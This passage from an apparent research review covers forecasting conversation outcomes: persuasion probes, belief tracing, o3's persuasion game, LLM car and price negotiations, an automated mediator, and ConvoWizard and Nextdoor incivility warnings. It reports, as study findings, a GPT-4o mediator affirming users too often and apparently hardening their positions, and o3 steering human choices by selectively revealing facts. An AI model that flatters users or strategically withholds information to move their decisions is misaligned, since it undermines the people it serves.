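Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.3, the total would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and p would be 0.69. Training the probe changes the weights and the constant but not the language model. Because the model has already computed the activations, a developer can run the probe after every turn with almost no extra computation.

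*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) trained a probe on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, using about 100 successful and 100 unsuccessful conversations written by GPT-4o. It tested the probe on the PersuasionForGood conversations about donating to charity and on a second collection, written by language models.

The probe did best at turns 8, 10 and 12 of the human conversations, which lasted about 20 turns, and in the last turn or two of the generated ones. People tended to chat first, decide in the middle and then say goodbye, while the generated listeners stayed sceptical until the end and then gave in. A forecaster trained only on generated conversations could therefore learn to predict a change of mind at the wrong time.

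The timing also shows that the probe was mostly detecting decisions that people had already expressed. It did poorly during the first seven turns, when a forecast would be most useful. It also became less accurate after people had decided, because it scored politeness as agreement. In one conversation, its estimate fell sharply when the listener refused to donate, then rose again when the speakers wished each other a nice day. Prompting the same language model directly produced peaks at about the same turns, so this pattern was not specific to the probe.

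A second set of probes, which estimated the listener's personality, gave an earlier signal. By turns 3 to 5, estimates of low agreeableness or high neuroticism identified many of the people who would refuse. This might work as a forecast, but the researchers chose the cut-offs after looking at examples from the same dataset. They also balanced the test sets by adding unsuccessful conversations written by GPT-4.1. A new set of human conversations would be a better test.

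### Tracing a listener's beliefs

Researchers can also ask people what they believe as the conversation goes on. In Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, GPT-5 tried to change people's views on propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid", always arguing against the side they had started on. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end.

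The main comparison involved 171 people. Two groups discussed a standard proposition, one by text and one by voice, and a third discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job. A control group rated a proposition but discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. All three persuasion groups changed their views more than the control group did, although the published group sizes appear to leave only nine people in the control group.

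The researchers grouped the ratings that 84 people gave after each message into two patterns. In one group, 44 people shifted by only about 4 points on average. The other 40 shifted by an average of about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. A forecaster that saw only the first few messages could overestimate how much these people would change.

Moore and colleagues then built a simulated listener around a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities. For example, someone who becomes more convinced that short videos damage attention spans should also become more convinced that social media make people stupid. After each message, a language model splits the argument into claims and marks which beliefs each claim supports or undermines. The network updates its probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new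 beliefs.

The researchers tested the simulated listener on smaller samples than the 171 people. GPT-5.4 rated 50 of the simulated listener's conversations for how human they seemed. They averaged 81.3 out of 100, compared with 80.0 for real participants and 64.7 for an ordinary language model playing the listener. A high rating doesn't show that the simulated listener responds as a particular person would.

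To test predictions of whether someone would change their mind, the researchers used 76 people who had discussed a single proposition and had also rated several related beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network's average error was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary language model. Predicting each person's outcome from that of another person with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. These differences are too small to show that the network is better at forecasting individuals.

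The network had a clearer advantage when the persuader was bad. The researchers wrote a program that only repeated that the proposition was true, or that it was false. On average, this program moved the ordinary simulated listener further than GPT-5 did. In one case it moved the listener by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one. Among six persuaders, the program ranked first or second with the two listeners that were ordinary language models and last with the network. Anyone who forecasts persuasion with an ordinary simulated listener could therefore wrongly conclude that repetition is persuasive.

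### Forecasting an average effect

A charity that sends the same appeal to 10,000 people needs to know the appeal's average effect, not how each person will react. The average effect is the average change among people who read the appeal minus the average change among similar people who didn't.

Averages are easier to measure than individual responses because much of the variation between people cancels out. Suppose two messages shift readers by 5 and 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between readers. An experiment with 2,000 readers per message would very probably show which was better. But if we compared one random reader of each message, the reader of the better one would shift further only about 53% of the time, assuming the shifts follow a normal distribution. Someone who knew both average effects exactly would therefore score little better than chance if we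 tested them on individuals.

An average can also be accurate without showing how much individuals differ. The 84 people in the belief-tracing study shifted by about 23 points on average, but one group hardly moved and another moved by 44.

Hoang and colleagues came closest to working with average effects. They used an earlier experiment in which ten people read each message and reported how much their belief had changed, on a scale from −100 to 100. They averaged the ten answers and built a formula that predicted the average from qualities such as how interesting the message was. When they applied the formula to Change My View, it identified successful replies with an accuracy of 54% to 64%, depending on which language model rated the qualities.

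This test used an estimate of the average effect to predict one person's response, so it doesn't show how well the formula predicts averages. Ten readers are too few to measure an average precisely. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the standard error of the average would be about 6 points, which is larger than the effect of many messages. In a direct test, a model would forecast the average effects of many new messages before an experiment with a control group measured them. None of the studies described here did this.

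### Persuading without forecasting

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a speaker has to predict how a listener will react in order to persuade them, using OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what other people do in terms of their beliefs and desires. Planning with it means working out what someone believes and wants, then choosing what to say to change their decision.

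In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, which in a scenario about AI policy are safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target will choose the persuader's proposal after learning a certain two of the missing effects, but will choose a different one after learning all of them. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and values, reveal those two effects and withhold the others.

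The first target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always made the best choice given what it knew. In later experiments the targets were people, who acted first on values the researchers assigned and then on their own values. In half the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

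| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Shown to the persuader | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Shown to the persuader | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Shown to the persuader | 94% | 54% |

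Revealing facts at random would succeed in at most about 10% of games. When o3 had to discover the bot's knowledge and values, it did no better than this, while people did much better. With human targets, however, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, though its leads were statistically significant only when the information was shown.

When o3 tried to persuade people who had assigned values and hidden information, it asked about their knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game, so better questions don't explain its success. It revealed 4.4 facts per game, while human persuaders revealed 1.9. The researchers calculated how the bot would have responded to the same facts and found that o3 would have won 2% of the games instead of 51%.

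This is partly because people are more helpful than the bot. They may say what they want without being asked, and they may choose the persuader's proposal if it doesn't leave them worse off. In the experiment with assigned values, the human targets' choices were never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and 19% of the time they were better. So o3's success there doesn't show that it tricked people into bad decisions. When people acted on their own values, o3 may also have changed what they cared about.

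The bot experiment doesn't prove that o3 lacks theory of mind either, since Moore and colleagues note that it may have trouble planning over several steps or with a partner that gives so little feedback. The human experiments were small. In the final one, o3 had only 23 games with hidden information and 18 without, after the researchers excluded games in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's own values.

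The results suggest that a model doesn't need to forecast a listener's response to influence it. A model could learn in training that detailed, informative messages tend to work, and then send them to everybody. Knowing more about the listener can still help, as o3's results with the bot show, and a program that selects replies by their predicted persuasiveness might benefit from better forecasts. But a model may be able to change minds even if it can't predict who will earn a delta, or never calculates a forecast at all. To find out how much a chatbot influences its users, developers need to measure users' views before and after they talk to it, and compare any changes with those in people who didn't.

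## Predicting how a negotiation will end

A model could forecast whether the two sides in a negotiation will reach a deal and, if they do, its price, whether it will favour one side, and whether either side will be unhappy with it. Evidence that helps to predict one of these outcomes may be useless for another.

### Four outcomes from one exchange

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models play the buyer and seller of a car and bargain over ten terms, including the price, the delivery date and the allowance for the buyer's old car. In one exchange, the buyer offers a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 allowance. The seller offers to include the accessories package, but asks to move the allowance back to $5,000.

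Whether the two sides reach a deal depends largely on their limits, the worst terms each would accept. They are only $2,000 apart on the allowance, and both are still offering something, which is encouraging. But if no package falls within both limits, a rational pair will fail to agree, however friendly they sound. A forecaster therefore needs clues about the limits, such as demands that one side keeps refusing, and an idea of how much time is left.

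The exchange contains no information about the price, so a forecaster would have to look back at earlier offers.

Forecasting who gains requires knowing what each term is worth to each side. The accessories might be worth $3,000 to this buyer, or nothing. Even when price is the only issue, the same price can be a good result or a bad one. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, measure how the two sides divide the gains from a sale:

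seller's share = (p − s) / (b − s)

The seller's share of the gains from a sale is (p − s)/(b − s), where p is the price, s is the lowest price the seller would accept and b is the highest the buyer would pay. Suppose the seller of a car would accept $25,000 and it sells for $30,000. The seller's share is 50% if the buyer would have paid up to $35,000, but 83% if the buyer's limit was $31,000. Buyers have good reason to hide their limits, so the transcript may not show which limit the buyer had.

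Satisfaction also depends on what people expected and how the other side treated them. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh et al., 2025) asked 20 people to compare pairs of negotiations and choose the better one. Profit alone predicted their choices with an AUC of 0.68, while a score that combined the price with how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted reached 0.80. These people were judging other people's deals, so researchers still have to ask the negotiators themselves whether they are satisfied.

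### What early talk and wording reveal

Before language models, researchers forecast negotiations from features that a computer could measure or count. For *Thin Slices of Negotiation*, Curhan and Pentland (2007) recorded business students playing a vice president and a middle manager negotiating the manager's pay and conditions in a new post. They analysed only the first five minutes of each negotiation, which could last up to 45. A computer measured how much each person spoke, how strongly each influenced when the other spoke, how much their pitch and volume varied, and how often they swapped very short remarks like "OK?" and "OK!". It did not analyse the words themselves.

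Together, these features explained 30% of the variance in the points that individuals earned. Talking more was associated with better results for vice presidents but not for managers, who did better when the pair swapped more short remarks. People whose voices varied more tended to earn less, while their partners earned more.

The same features were clues to who would gain, but they explained none of the variance in a pair's combined points. We also can't tell from them whether a pair would reach a deal, because the researchers dropped the four pairs that failed to agree within the specified range. The 30% figure may be too high for new negotiations, since the researchers measured it on the same 50 pairs they used to fit their formula. A language model that reads only a transcript also has no access to pitch or volume.

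Sokolova, Nastase and Szpakowicz (2008), in *The Telling Tail*, used only the words in negotiators' messages to predict whether there would be a deal. They studied 2,557 online negotiations over bicycle parts, in which people, many of them taking business courses, had up to three weeks to agree. The programs checked which of 123 words related to negotiation appeared in the messages. The best results were about 75% accurate, compared with 55% for always predicting a deal.

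Later messages were more informative than earlier ones, which the researchers attribute to the approaching deadline. One program was 75.3% accurate when given only the second half of each negotiation, and 73.6% accurate when given both halves. Another was still about 74% accurate (calculated from the published figures) with only the last ninth of the text, roughly one message. But the last message may accept an offer or break off the talks, in which case the program is detecting the result rather than forecasting it.

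### How sure the speakers are

Negotiators act on what they believe will happen, even if they are wrong. Suppose a buyer can accept an offer now and gain $3,000, or hold out for one that would bring $5,000. If the seller refuses, the talks end and the buyer gains nothing. Holding out is worthwhile only if the seller is more than 60% likely to agree.

Suppose the real chance is 40%. A buyer who believes it is 80% will hold out, and the negotiation will probably fail. A buyer who correctly believes it is 40% will accept, and the deal is certain. To forecast whether there will be a deal, an observer has to estimate both the real chance and the buyer's belief about it. Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, call the difference between them false uncertainty:

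false uncertainty = P − p

where P is the speaker's estimate and p is the true probability. For the overconfident buyer, it is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

Sicilia and Alikhani tested whether language models could estimate how certain speakers were, but about simpler matters than whether they would reach a deal. In the CaSiNo campsite negotiations, the models had to predict how certain each camper was of being more satisfied than they would be by chance. The researchers derived the correct answers by converting the campers' five-point ratings of their own satisfaction into probabilities. The test is therefore closer to predicting how strongly people felt about a deal than to predicting whether they expected one.

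The models' original estimates were far worse than always predicting the average. After a correction based on about 100 examples, the best model explained 3.9% of the variance on the negotiations, and seven models averaged 2.0%. The paper's headline figure of up to 7% comes from conversations about booking hotels and restaurants, where people have more reason to say what they want. One model reached 12.5% when the correction used about 800 examples.

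People weren't much better at a similar task. After video calls between strangers, participants' guesses about how much their partner liked them explained only 2.7% of the variance, even with the correction. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But negotiators often hide what they think, and a more capable model can't recover information that isn't in the conversation.

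### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino and colleagues gave some of the models playing car buyers and sellers a ranked list of the other side's preferences. Each model had randomly chosen priorities, and the researchers ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. They scored each deal from 0, the worst a side could accept, to 1, its ideal. The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025.

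| Who had the other side's preferences | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the list to the seller raised the buyer's average score by 0.069. The seller's own score fell by 0.044, although this drop could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-R1, another open model, the buyer gained almost the same amount and the seller again gained nothing.

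These averages appear to include only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, Qwen's buyers averaged about 0.56 whether or not the seller had the list, because more negotiations failed when the seller had it. The seller's average fell from 0.39 without the list to 0.31 with it. DeepSeek's negotiations didn't fail more often with the list, so its buyers still scored higher when the seller had it.

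The models' written reasoning did reflect the information. The researchers compared its statements about what the other side wanted with that side's true priorities. For buyers with the list, accuracy passed 70% by the middle of the negotiation. These buyers were partly repeating their prompts. However, models without the list also did better than chance, so they were inferring something from the conversation.

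To see what went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues compared how far each new offer moved towards the other side's wishes with how far it moved towards the model's own:

concession = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

own gain = average of (sign × Δ) over the model's top priorities

Δ is the change in a term, measured on a common scale. In the first formula, d is +1 if the model predicts that the other side wants more of that term and −1 if it predicts that they want less. In the second, the sign is +1 if the model's own goal is more of the term and −1 if its goal is less. Suppose a model is the seller, and its two priorities are a high price and a late delivery date. It predicts that the buyer wants a lower price, so it cuts the price by 0.2 and makes delivery 0.1 later. The concession is 0.2, and the seller's own gain is (−0.2 + 0.1)/2 = −0.05.

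When the models made concessions, their own gain was typically close to zero or negative, whereas a good bargainer would usually get something valuable in return. Sellers who gave up the car model or interior they preferred, for example, got almost the same price as sellers who didn't.

In the next experiment, both sides had to plan a trade before every offer, naming something to give and something to demand. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and among informed Qwen models the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. The exchange about the old car comes from this experiment. Each offer makes sense on its own, but the seller's demand reverses the buyer's.

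Language models can sometimes close this gap between knowing what someone wants and profiting from it. In the persuasion game described earlier, o3 did far better against the rational bot once it could see what the bot knew and valued. The car negotiation may have been harder because it required a series of trades with a partner who was also bargaining, whereas the persuasion game required finding two useful facts. The instructions may also have contributed to the gap. The car negotiators were told to seek the best outcome for themselves, but also that making a deal was important and that they should seriously consider any reasonable offer.

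### Opening offers and training

The car's final price was much more closely related to the first price either side proposed than to how much the two sides cared about price. This alone doesn't prove that the opening offer caused the result, because the researchers didn't choose the opening prices. Oh and colleagues did set a camera's starting price, and when they lowered it from $550 to $520, the average final price fell by $5 to $15, depending on which of three older Gemini models was buying.

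An observer can use the opening offer to forecast the final price without knowing much about either person. But a model that makes the opening offer helps to set the price it is forecasting.

Bergemann and colleagues found that an aggressive opening can work even when neither side knows the other's limit. They tested this in 15,000 negotiations over the price of a single item between five models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times the lowest price it could accept, then conceded quickly. The other models opened at about twice theirs. When a profitable deal was possible, o3 reached one 95.6% of the time and took 77.0% of the gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, got the smallest share of any buyer and closed the fewest deals.

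They also trained two small Qwen3 models to bargain. Imitating DeepSeek-R1's negotiations increased the models' share of the gains by at least 15 percentage points in every test, but usually made them reach fewer deals. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the larger model went from closing 97.3% of possible deals to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 99.0%, but the model's share of the gains fell to about its original level. Much of this happened because the outcome reward was zero for walking away, even when that was the right decision, and positive for any profitable deal.

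So training can change how well a model bargains without teaching it to predict the other side. Neither experiment shows whether a trained model would make better use of a list of preferences, because the car experiment used models with no special training in bargaining and nobody in the bilateral trade experiment received such a list. But the trade experiment does show how quickly a forecast can go out of date. An observer who learned from the original seller that nearly every negotiation ends in a deal would have been wrong roughly half the time after the first round of training.

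### What automated mediators predict

A mediator often talks to each side privately before they meet, to find out what they want and help them prepare. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built a system that does this with GPT-4o. One part talks to the person, while another estimates their priorities, emotional state and how cooperative they are. These estimates help the system decide what to ask next.

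In the first experiment, 38 students prepared for a dispute with imaginary roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the system and 18 to professional mediators. The system's estimates of what people wanted had a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the mediators.

The system forecast one person's preferences, not whether the roommates would agree. It had no information about what the other roommates wanted, so it couldn't determine whether an agreement was possible. No negotiation followed the preparation, so we don't know whether the more accurate estimates would have led to better agreements. Bergen and Kraus plan to run the system with everyone in a dispute at once, which would provide information about both sides.

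The conversation may also change the preferences that the system is trying to estimate. On a five-point scale, people rated the issues an average of 0.20 points more important after talking to the system, but 0.36 points less important after talking to a human mediator. The researchers suspect that the system made people less flexible by agreeing with them too much. About 37% of its messages affirmed what the person had said, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. In a second experiment with 22 students, the researchers instructed the system to challenge vague answers, and the share of its messages that affirmed the person fell to 17%. A mediator that records someone's priorities at the start of a conversation may need to ask again at the end, because its own replies could have strengthened them.

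## What happens when people are shown the forecast

Researchers have run only small tests of what happens when speakers or moderators see a forecast that a conversation will derail, although the neighbourhood network Nextdoor already shows such warnings to its users.

### A warning beside the reply box

In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) tested ConvoWizard, a browser extension that shows forecasts to people on Change My View while they write. When someone clicks "reply", the extension sends the thread to CRAFT, the forecasting model from 2019. If CRAFT puts the probability of an uncivil next comment above 0.55, a box turns red and warns that the discussion is tense. The extension then sends the draft to CRAFT every five seconds, and a second box shows whether posting it would raise or lower the tension. If Ana typed a sharp answer to Ben, this box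 might turn red, then green if she softened it.

The boxes describe the tension but include no advice on what to post and no judgment about who is to blame. The researchers planned the study with the forum's moderators and admitted only people who had posted there before, because a troll could use the tool to write comments that set off warnings.

In the first phase, 47 people used the tool for a month and answered a survey. In the second, 14 people completed a two-month experiment. Each time they began replying under a new post, the extension randomly showed or hid the boxes for that post. It recorded their drafts and CRAFT's forecasts either way. The researchers matched each reply written with the boxes to one the same person wrote without them at a similar level of risk, which gave 334 pairs.

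| Measure | Tense threads, boxes hidden | Tense threads, boxes shown | Calm threads, boxes hidden | Calm threads, boxes shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drafting time | 174.2 s | 189.5 s | 124.3 s | 133.4 s |
| Correlation between time and risk score | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Replies in a formal style | 81.8% | 87.1% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| Sentences that are questions | 15.3% | 20.4% | 11.6% | 14.3% |

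When people could see the boxes in tense threads, they spent 9% longer on their replies, asked more questions and wrote more formally. These differences were statistically significant only in tense threads, which the researchers take as a sign that people were reacting to the warnings. But people also spent 7% longer on replies in calm threads, so the study doesn't show that the effect was limited to tense ones.

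The correlations measure how CRAFT's risk score changed as people wrote. In tense threads, the score tended to rise slightly when the boxes were hidden and fall slightly when they were visible. In calm threads, it fell either way, but less when the boxes were visible.

A falling score is weak evidence of a calmer reply, because participants could see the score and reword their replies to lower it. One reported, "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange." Another avoided words that seemed to set off the tool, such as "you". These edits may lower CRAFT's estimate without making the reply less hostile to Ben. They may also make the reply less persuasive, which matters on a forum that exists to change views. At least one participant thought the rewording had made their replies too "wishy-washy" to change anyone's view.

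### What the users thought

Most participants liked the tool. Of the 35 who had noticed changes in the box about their draft, 27 found it at least somewhat useful. Nineteen said it had helped them avoid a fight, and 19 said it had stopped them from posting something they might have regretted. Participants trusted the tool's assessments of their drafts more than its assessments of threads. Of the 47 participants, 15 thought it was worse than they were at judging a draft, and 22 thought it was worse than they were at telling whether a discussion was getting tense.

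Of the 47 people, 29 said the tool had "sometimes", "often" or "very often" called a discussion tense when it wasn't. This is the 62% that Kim and colleagues cite, but only eight people chose "often" or "very often". About a third said the tool had at least "sometimes" missed tension. People were judging whether a thread was tense, not whether an attack followed, so their answers don't measure the tool's false positive rate.

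A few users began to ignore the tool. One wrote that it seemed to find tension everywhere, and another stopped paying much attention because the feedback on drafts kept changing back and forth. Nearly half of all users wanted the tool to explain its judgements.

### Did the conversations end differently?

Chang and colleagues compared how people drafted their replies but not how the threads ended, so their study doesn't show whether seeing the forecast changes the outcome. They leave the later effects to future research. Random assignment would have allowed them to compare endings, but with 334 pairs they could have detected only a large effect.

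The design also makes it hard to see lasting changes. The same people wrote with and without the boxes, so someone who learned to ask more questions in one thread might have kept doing so in the next, where the boxes were hidden. This would make the tool look less effective than it was. The participants had volunteered for a study of civility, so they may have responded to warnings better than most people would.

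The 19 people who said they had avoided a fight can't know what would have happened without the warning. What people report can also differ from what they later do, so a survey can't settle whether ConvoWizard works. For example, in a Reddit experiment, *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked with users who had posted toxic comments. A sizable minority of the users reflected on their behaviour, and some expressed a willingness to change it. But the researchers couldn't detect any change in behaviour compared with a control group, and users who had reflective conversations didn't improve more than those who had hostile ones. The chatbots stepped in after a toxic comment and showed no forecasts, so we can't judge ConvoWizard from this result.

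Cornell University's *ConvoWizard* project planned a larger study with Wikipedia editors, with recruitment set for June 2023. Editors would use the extension on talk pages and noticeboards for at least two months and answer surveys before and after. In July 2024 the project page still listed the results as "TBD", and the group doesn't appear to have published any since. The plan describes recording drafts with the tool switched on and mentions no control condition, so even a completed study might not have shown what the warnings changed.

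Nobody appears to have published a field experiment, in 2025, 2026 or earlier, that showed people live forecasts and measured how their conversations ended.

### Showing forecasts to moderators

In *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022), Schluger, Chang and colleagues interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators and let them try a tool that also used CRAFT. The tool ranked live discussions on eight talk pages, including those for Donald Trump and global warming, by their risk of derailing. Arrows showed whether each risk was rising or falling. In one published example, the riskiest of 78 discussions, with a score of 0.776, was about how to spell Kim Jong-un's name in the Latin alphabet.

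The administrators already tried to prevent fights by joining discussions to bring them back to the topic or reminding people of the rules. Wikipedia doesn't let them block anyone for something that hasn't happened yet. They mainly struggled to find the right discussions among so many. One compared a missed argument to a hand grenade that goes off after you have walked down the street. Five said the scores and arrows would help them find these discussions.

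Even a correct forecast could lead a moderator to post a comment that makes the argument worse. One administrator had largely given up on asking people to calm down, because editors assume that an administrator who turns up is about to punish them.

The administrators also noticed that the tool forecast too narrow an outcome. One disagreed with a high score because they expected the angry editor to leave instead of replying. A discussion that ends this way is recorded as civil, but Wikipedia may have lost an editor. The same could happen with ConvoWizard if a warning persuades someone to abandon a discussion.

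These were one-hour interviews with administrators who had recommended one another. The interviews show that moderators might want such a tool, but the researchers didn't measure whether it prevented any attacks.

### Reminders on Nextdoor

Nextdoor (2022) introduced a "Constructive Conversations Reminder" in May 2022. If a model predicts from the whole comment thread that the conversation is likely to become heated, users see a message before they start writing. The message tells them that they can set the tone and suggests challenging "the idea, not the person". It doesn't show a probability, so users can't tell how high the risk is.

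Nextdoor has published few figures on the effects of its thread reminder. Its *Transparency Report 2022* (2023) describes the reminder but gives no results for it. The report's best-known figure, that people edited or withheld 36% of their posts after a reminder, is for the older Kindness Reminder, which detects offensive language already in a draft and doesn't forecast the conversation.

The company also showed reminders before the 2022 US midterm elections. According to Engadget's *Nextdoor is trying to prevent neighbors from arguing about the midterms*, the reminders appeared when the system detected or anticipated hurtful language. People edited or withheld nearly 30% of their contributions after seeing one, but this figure combines reminders based on forecasts with those based on detected language. Without a control group, we also don't know how many people would have edited their posts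 anyway.

Nextdoor's *Transparency Report 2023* (2024) comes closer to measuring an outcome. By then the Kindness Reminder could suggest a politer version written by AI, and 26% of those who saw a suggestion used it. The company says its two kinds of Kindness Reminder led users to create 15% less content that broke its rules, but doesn't explain how it calculated this. The report also found that fewer than 0.5% of users wrote nearly 60% of the content that moderators removed. A reminder shown to everyone who joins a tense thread will therefore mostly reach people who weren't going to break the rules.

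### Why a successful warning looks like a mistake

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 1,000 tense threads a 0.60 probability of ending in an attack, so 600 of them will if nobody sees the forecast. Now suppose the forum warns the speakers, which prevents half of the attacks. The table compares the two results.

| | Forecast hidden | Forecast shown |
|---|---|---|
| Threads with a forecast of 0.60 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
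| Attacks | 600 | 300 |
| Apparent false alarms | 400 | 700 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The warnings prevented 300 attacks, but this makes the forecaster look less accurate. Those 300 threads are now among its 700 apparent false alarms, and the other 400 would have stayed calm without a warning. An individual transcript doesn't show which group a thread belongs to.

The problem gets worse if the developers retrain the model on these threads. Because of the warnings, only 30% of them ended in an attack, so the model learns to forecast 0.30 for similar tense threads. If the forum shows a warning only when the forecast is above 0.50, the warnings stop and the attacks return to 60%. Retraining the model again on the new threads would bring the warnings back.

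*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites research showing that retraining can also raise a model's false positive rate if the new data comes from people who relied too much on its predictions. This could happen on Change My View, where the labels come from moderators. A moderator who sees a high forecast might remove a borderline comment they would otherwise have left up. The forecast would then look correct even though it hadn't changed what the speakers wrote.

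Such records are hard to interpret. Inman's *Nextdoor tries to curb incivility with kindness reminders* (2019) reported that Nextdoor's Kindness Reminder appeared less and less often in the neighbourhoods that tested it, and suggests that users may have become more polite. Users may instead have learned which words to avoid, or the system's criteria for rudeness may have changed, since it learned from comments that users flagged.

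### Hiding the forecast in half of the threads

Developers can avoid this confusion by computing a forecast for every thread but showing it in only a random half. They can then check how accurate the forecasts are when nobody reads them, and compare attack rates between the two halves to measure the effect of the warnings. In the example, the hidden forecasts are correct, because 60% of those threads end in an attack, and the warnings lower the risk by 30 percentage points.

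Threads where the forecast was hidden are also safer to train on, because a model trained on them learns what happens without a warning, which is the information needed to decide whether to give one. ConvoWizard already had most of what such a trial requires, since it randomized when the boxes were shown and recorded CRAFT's scores either way. A full trial would also need to follow every thread to its end and either show the forecast to everyone in a thread or hide it from all of them, because one person's softened reply changes what the others write.

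If the warnings work, hiding them in 1,000 tense threads allows 300 attacks that the forum could have prevented. A forum that already has good evidence that its warnings work could hide them in only a tenth of threads, although it would then collect clean training data more slowly. If people carry new habits from one thread to another, even the threads without warnings don't show what the forum would be like without the tool. To measure that, researchers would have to compare communities that use the tool with communities that don't.

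### Testing for influence before building a model

Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test that developers can run before training a forecaster. They randomly assign each case a prediction of "yes" or "no", let people react to the prediction, and record the outcome. If the outcome is significantly more common in one group than in the other, the predictions are influencing it.

The coin toss is essential because the model puts its warnings on tense threads. On an ordinary forum, threads with warnings would probably end in attacks more often than threads without them, even if the warnings had no effect. A random prediction is unrelated to the thread, so only the prediction itself can explain a difference between the groups.

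Gower-Winter and Krempl also estimate how many cases each group needs:

N = χ² × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

Here a₀ and a₁ are the probabilities of the outcome in the two groups, and χ² is 3.841 for the usual 5% significance level. The same formula works for comparing threads where the forecast is hidden with threads where it is visible.

| Attacks without a warning | Attacks with a warning | Threads needed in each group |
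|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 22 |
| 40% | 30% | 175 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 444 |
| 5% | 4% | about 3,300 |

These are minimums, because a test with exactly this many threads would detect a real effect only about half the time. Roughly twice as many threads would raise that chance to 80%. ConvoWizard's 334 pairs were therefore too few to reliably detect even a halving of attacks from 5% to 2.5%. A forum could save time by testing only tense threads, where attacks are more common.

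The simple version of the test assumes that predictions affect every case in the same way. Suppose a warning lowers the risk from 40% to 20% in half of the threads, where it calms people down, but raises it to 60% in the other half, where it makes them defensive. The average stays at 40%, so the test would find no effect. Developers would have to test each kind of thread separately, which requires more data.

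Showing people random predictions also raises an ethical problem, because it would mislead some of them. Some people in friendly discussions would read that an attack was likely, and some in hostile ones would read that it was unlikely. An experiment that either shows or hides the model's actual forecast avoids this problem, but it can't test how people would respond to a different number.

### Do warnings silence people or single them out?

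Chang and colleagues acknowledge that warnings could discourage people from disagreeing at all, or push them to disagree only in an approved tone. They expect this danger to be greatest in controversial debates, where disagreement is easily confused with incivility and marginalized people may have the most to lose by staying quiet. One participant reported that discussions about a slur always turned the box red, even when people were only quoting the word, so someone explaining why the slur is hurtful would presumably have seen the same warning.

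Schluger and colleagues mainly reply that the tool only informs people. It doesn't remove comments or ban anyone, and users can ignore it. They add that existing moderation is harmful too, because it acts after the damage is done and its punishments drive away valuable editors.

These are good reasons to test warnings, but they don't rule out that warnings discourage legitimate disagreement. Of the 35 people who noticed the feedback on their drafts, 21 said it had affected whether they posted. The study doesn't report whether the replies they held back were insults or fair criticism. Forty of the 47 participants said the thread warnings never or rarely seemed biased, but they were a small group of volunteers, and the tool might treat other users differently. A randomized trial could measure any loss of legitimate disagreement by counting abandoned replies and deltas as well as attacks. If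 attacks and deltas both fell, the forum might be getting calmer because people had stopped arguing.

A forecast can also make one speaker look dangerous. Five of the nine Wikipedia administrators wanted information about the people in a discussion, such as their usernames or past activity. One suggested showing how a person's comments usually score, but admitted this was "Big Brother territory". Administrators also wanted to know who had caused an argument, because some editors politely provoke others into losing their temper.

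Schluger and colleagues advise against using forecasts for either purpose. CRAFT learns which words tend to come before an attack, not what causes it, so it can't distinguish the person who provoked a fight from the person who was provoked. Its mistakes may also affect marginalized groups most, and a permanent score would attach those mistakes to particular people.

Ranking discussions instead of people avoids part of this problem. But the researchers' tool also displays the forecast after each comment, next to the commenter's name. If the score jumps after Ben's comment, a moderator may blame Ben even if Ana had been provoking him. Showing only the overall score would make this less likely, but moderators would find it harder to see when the forecast was wrong.

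## The theory of predictions that change what they predict

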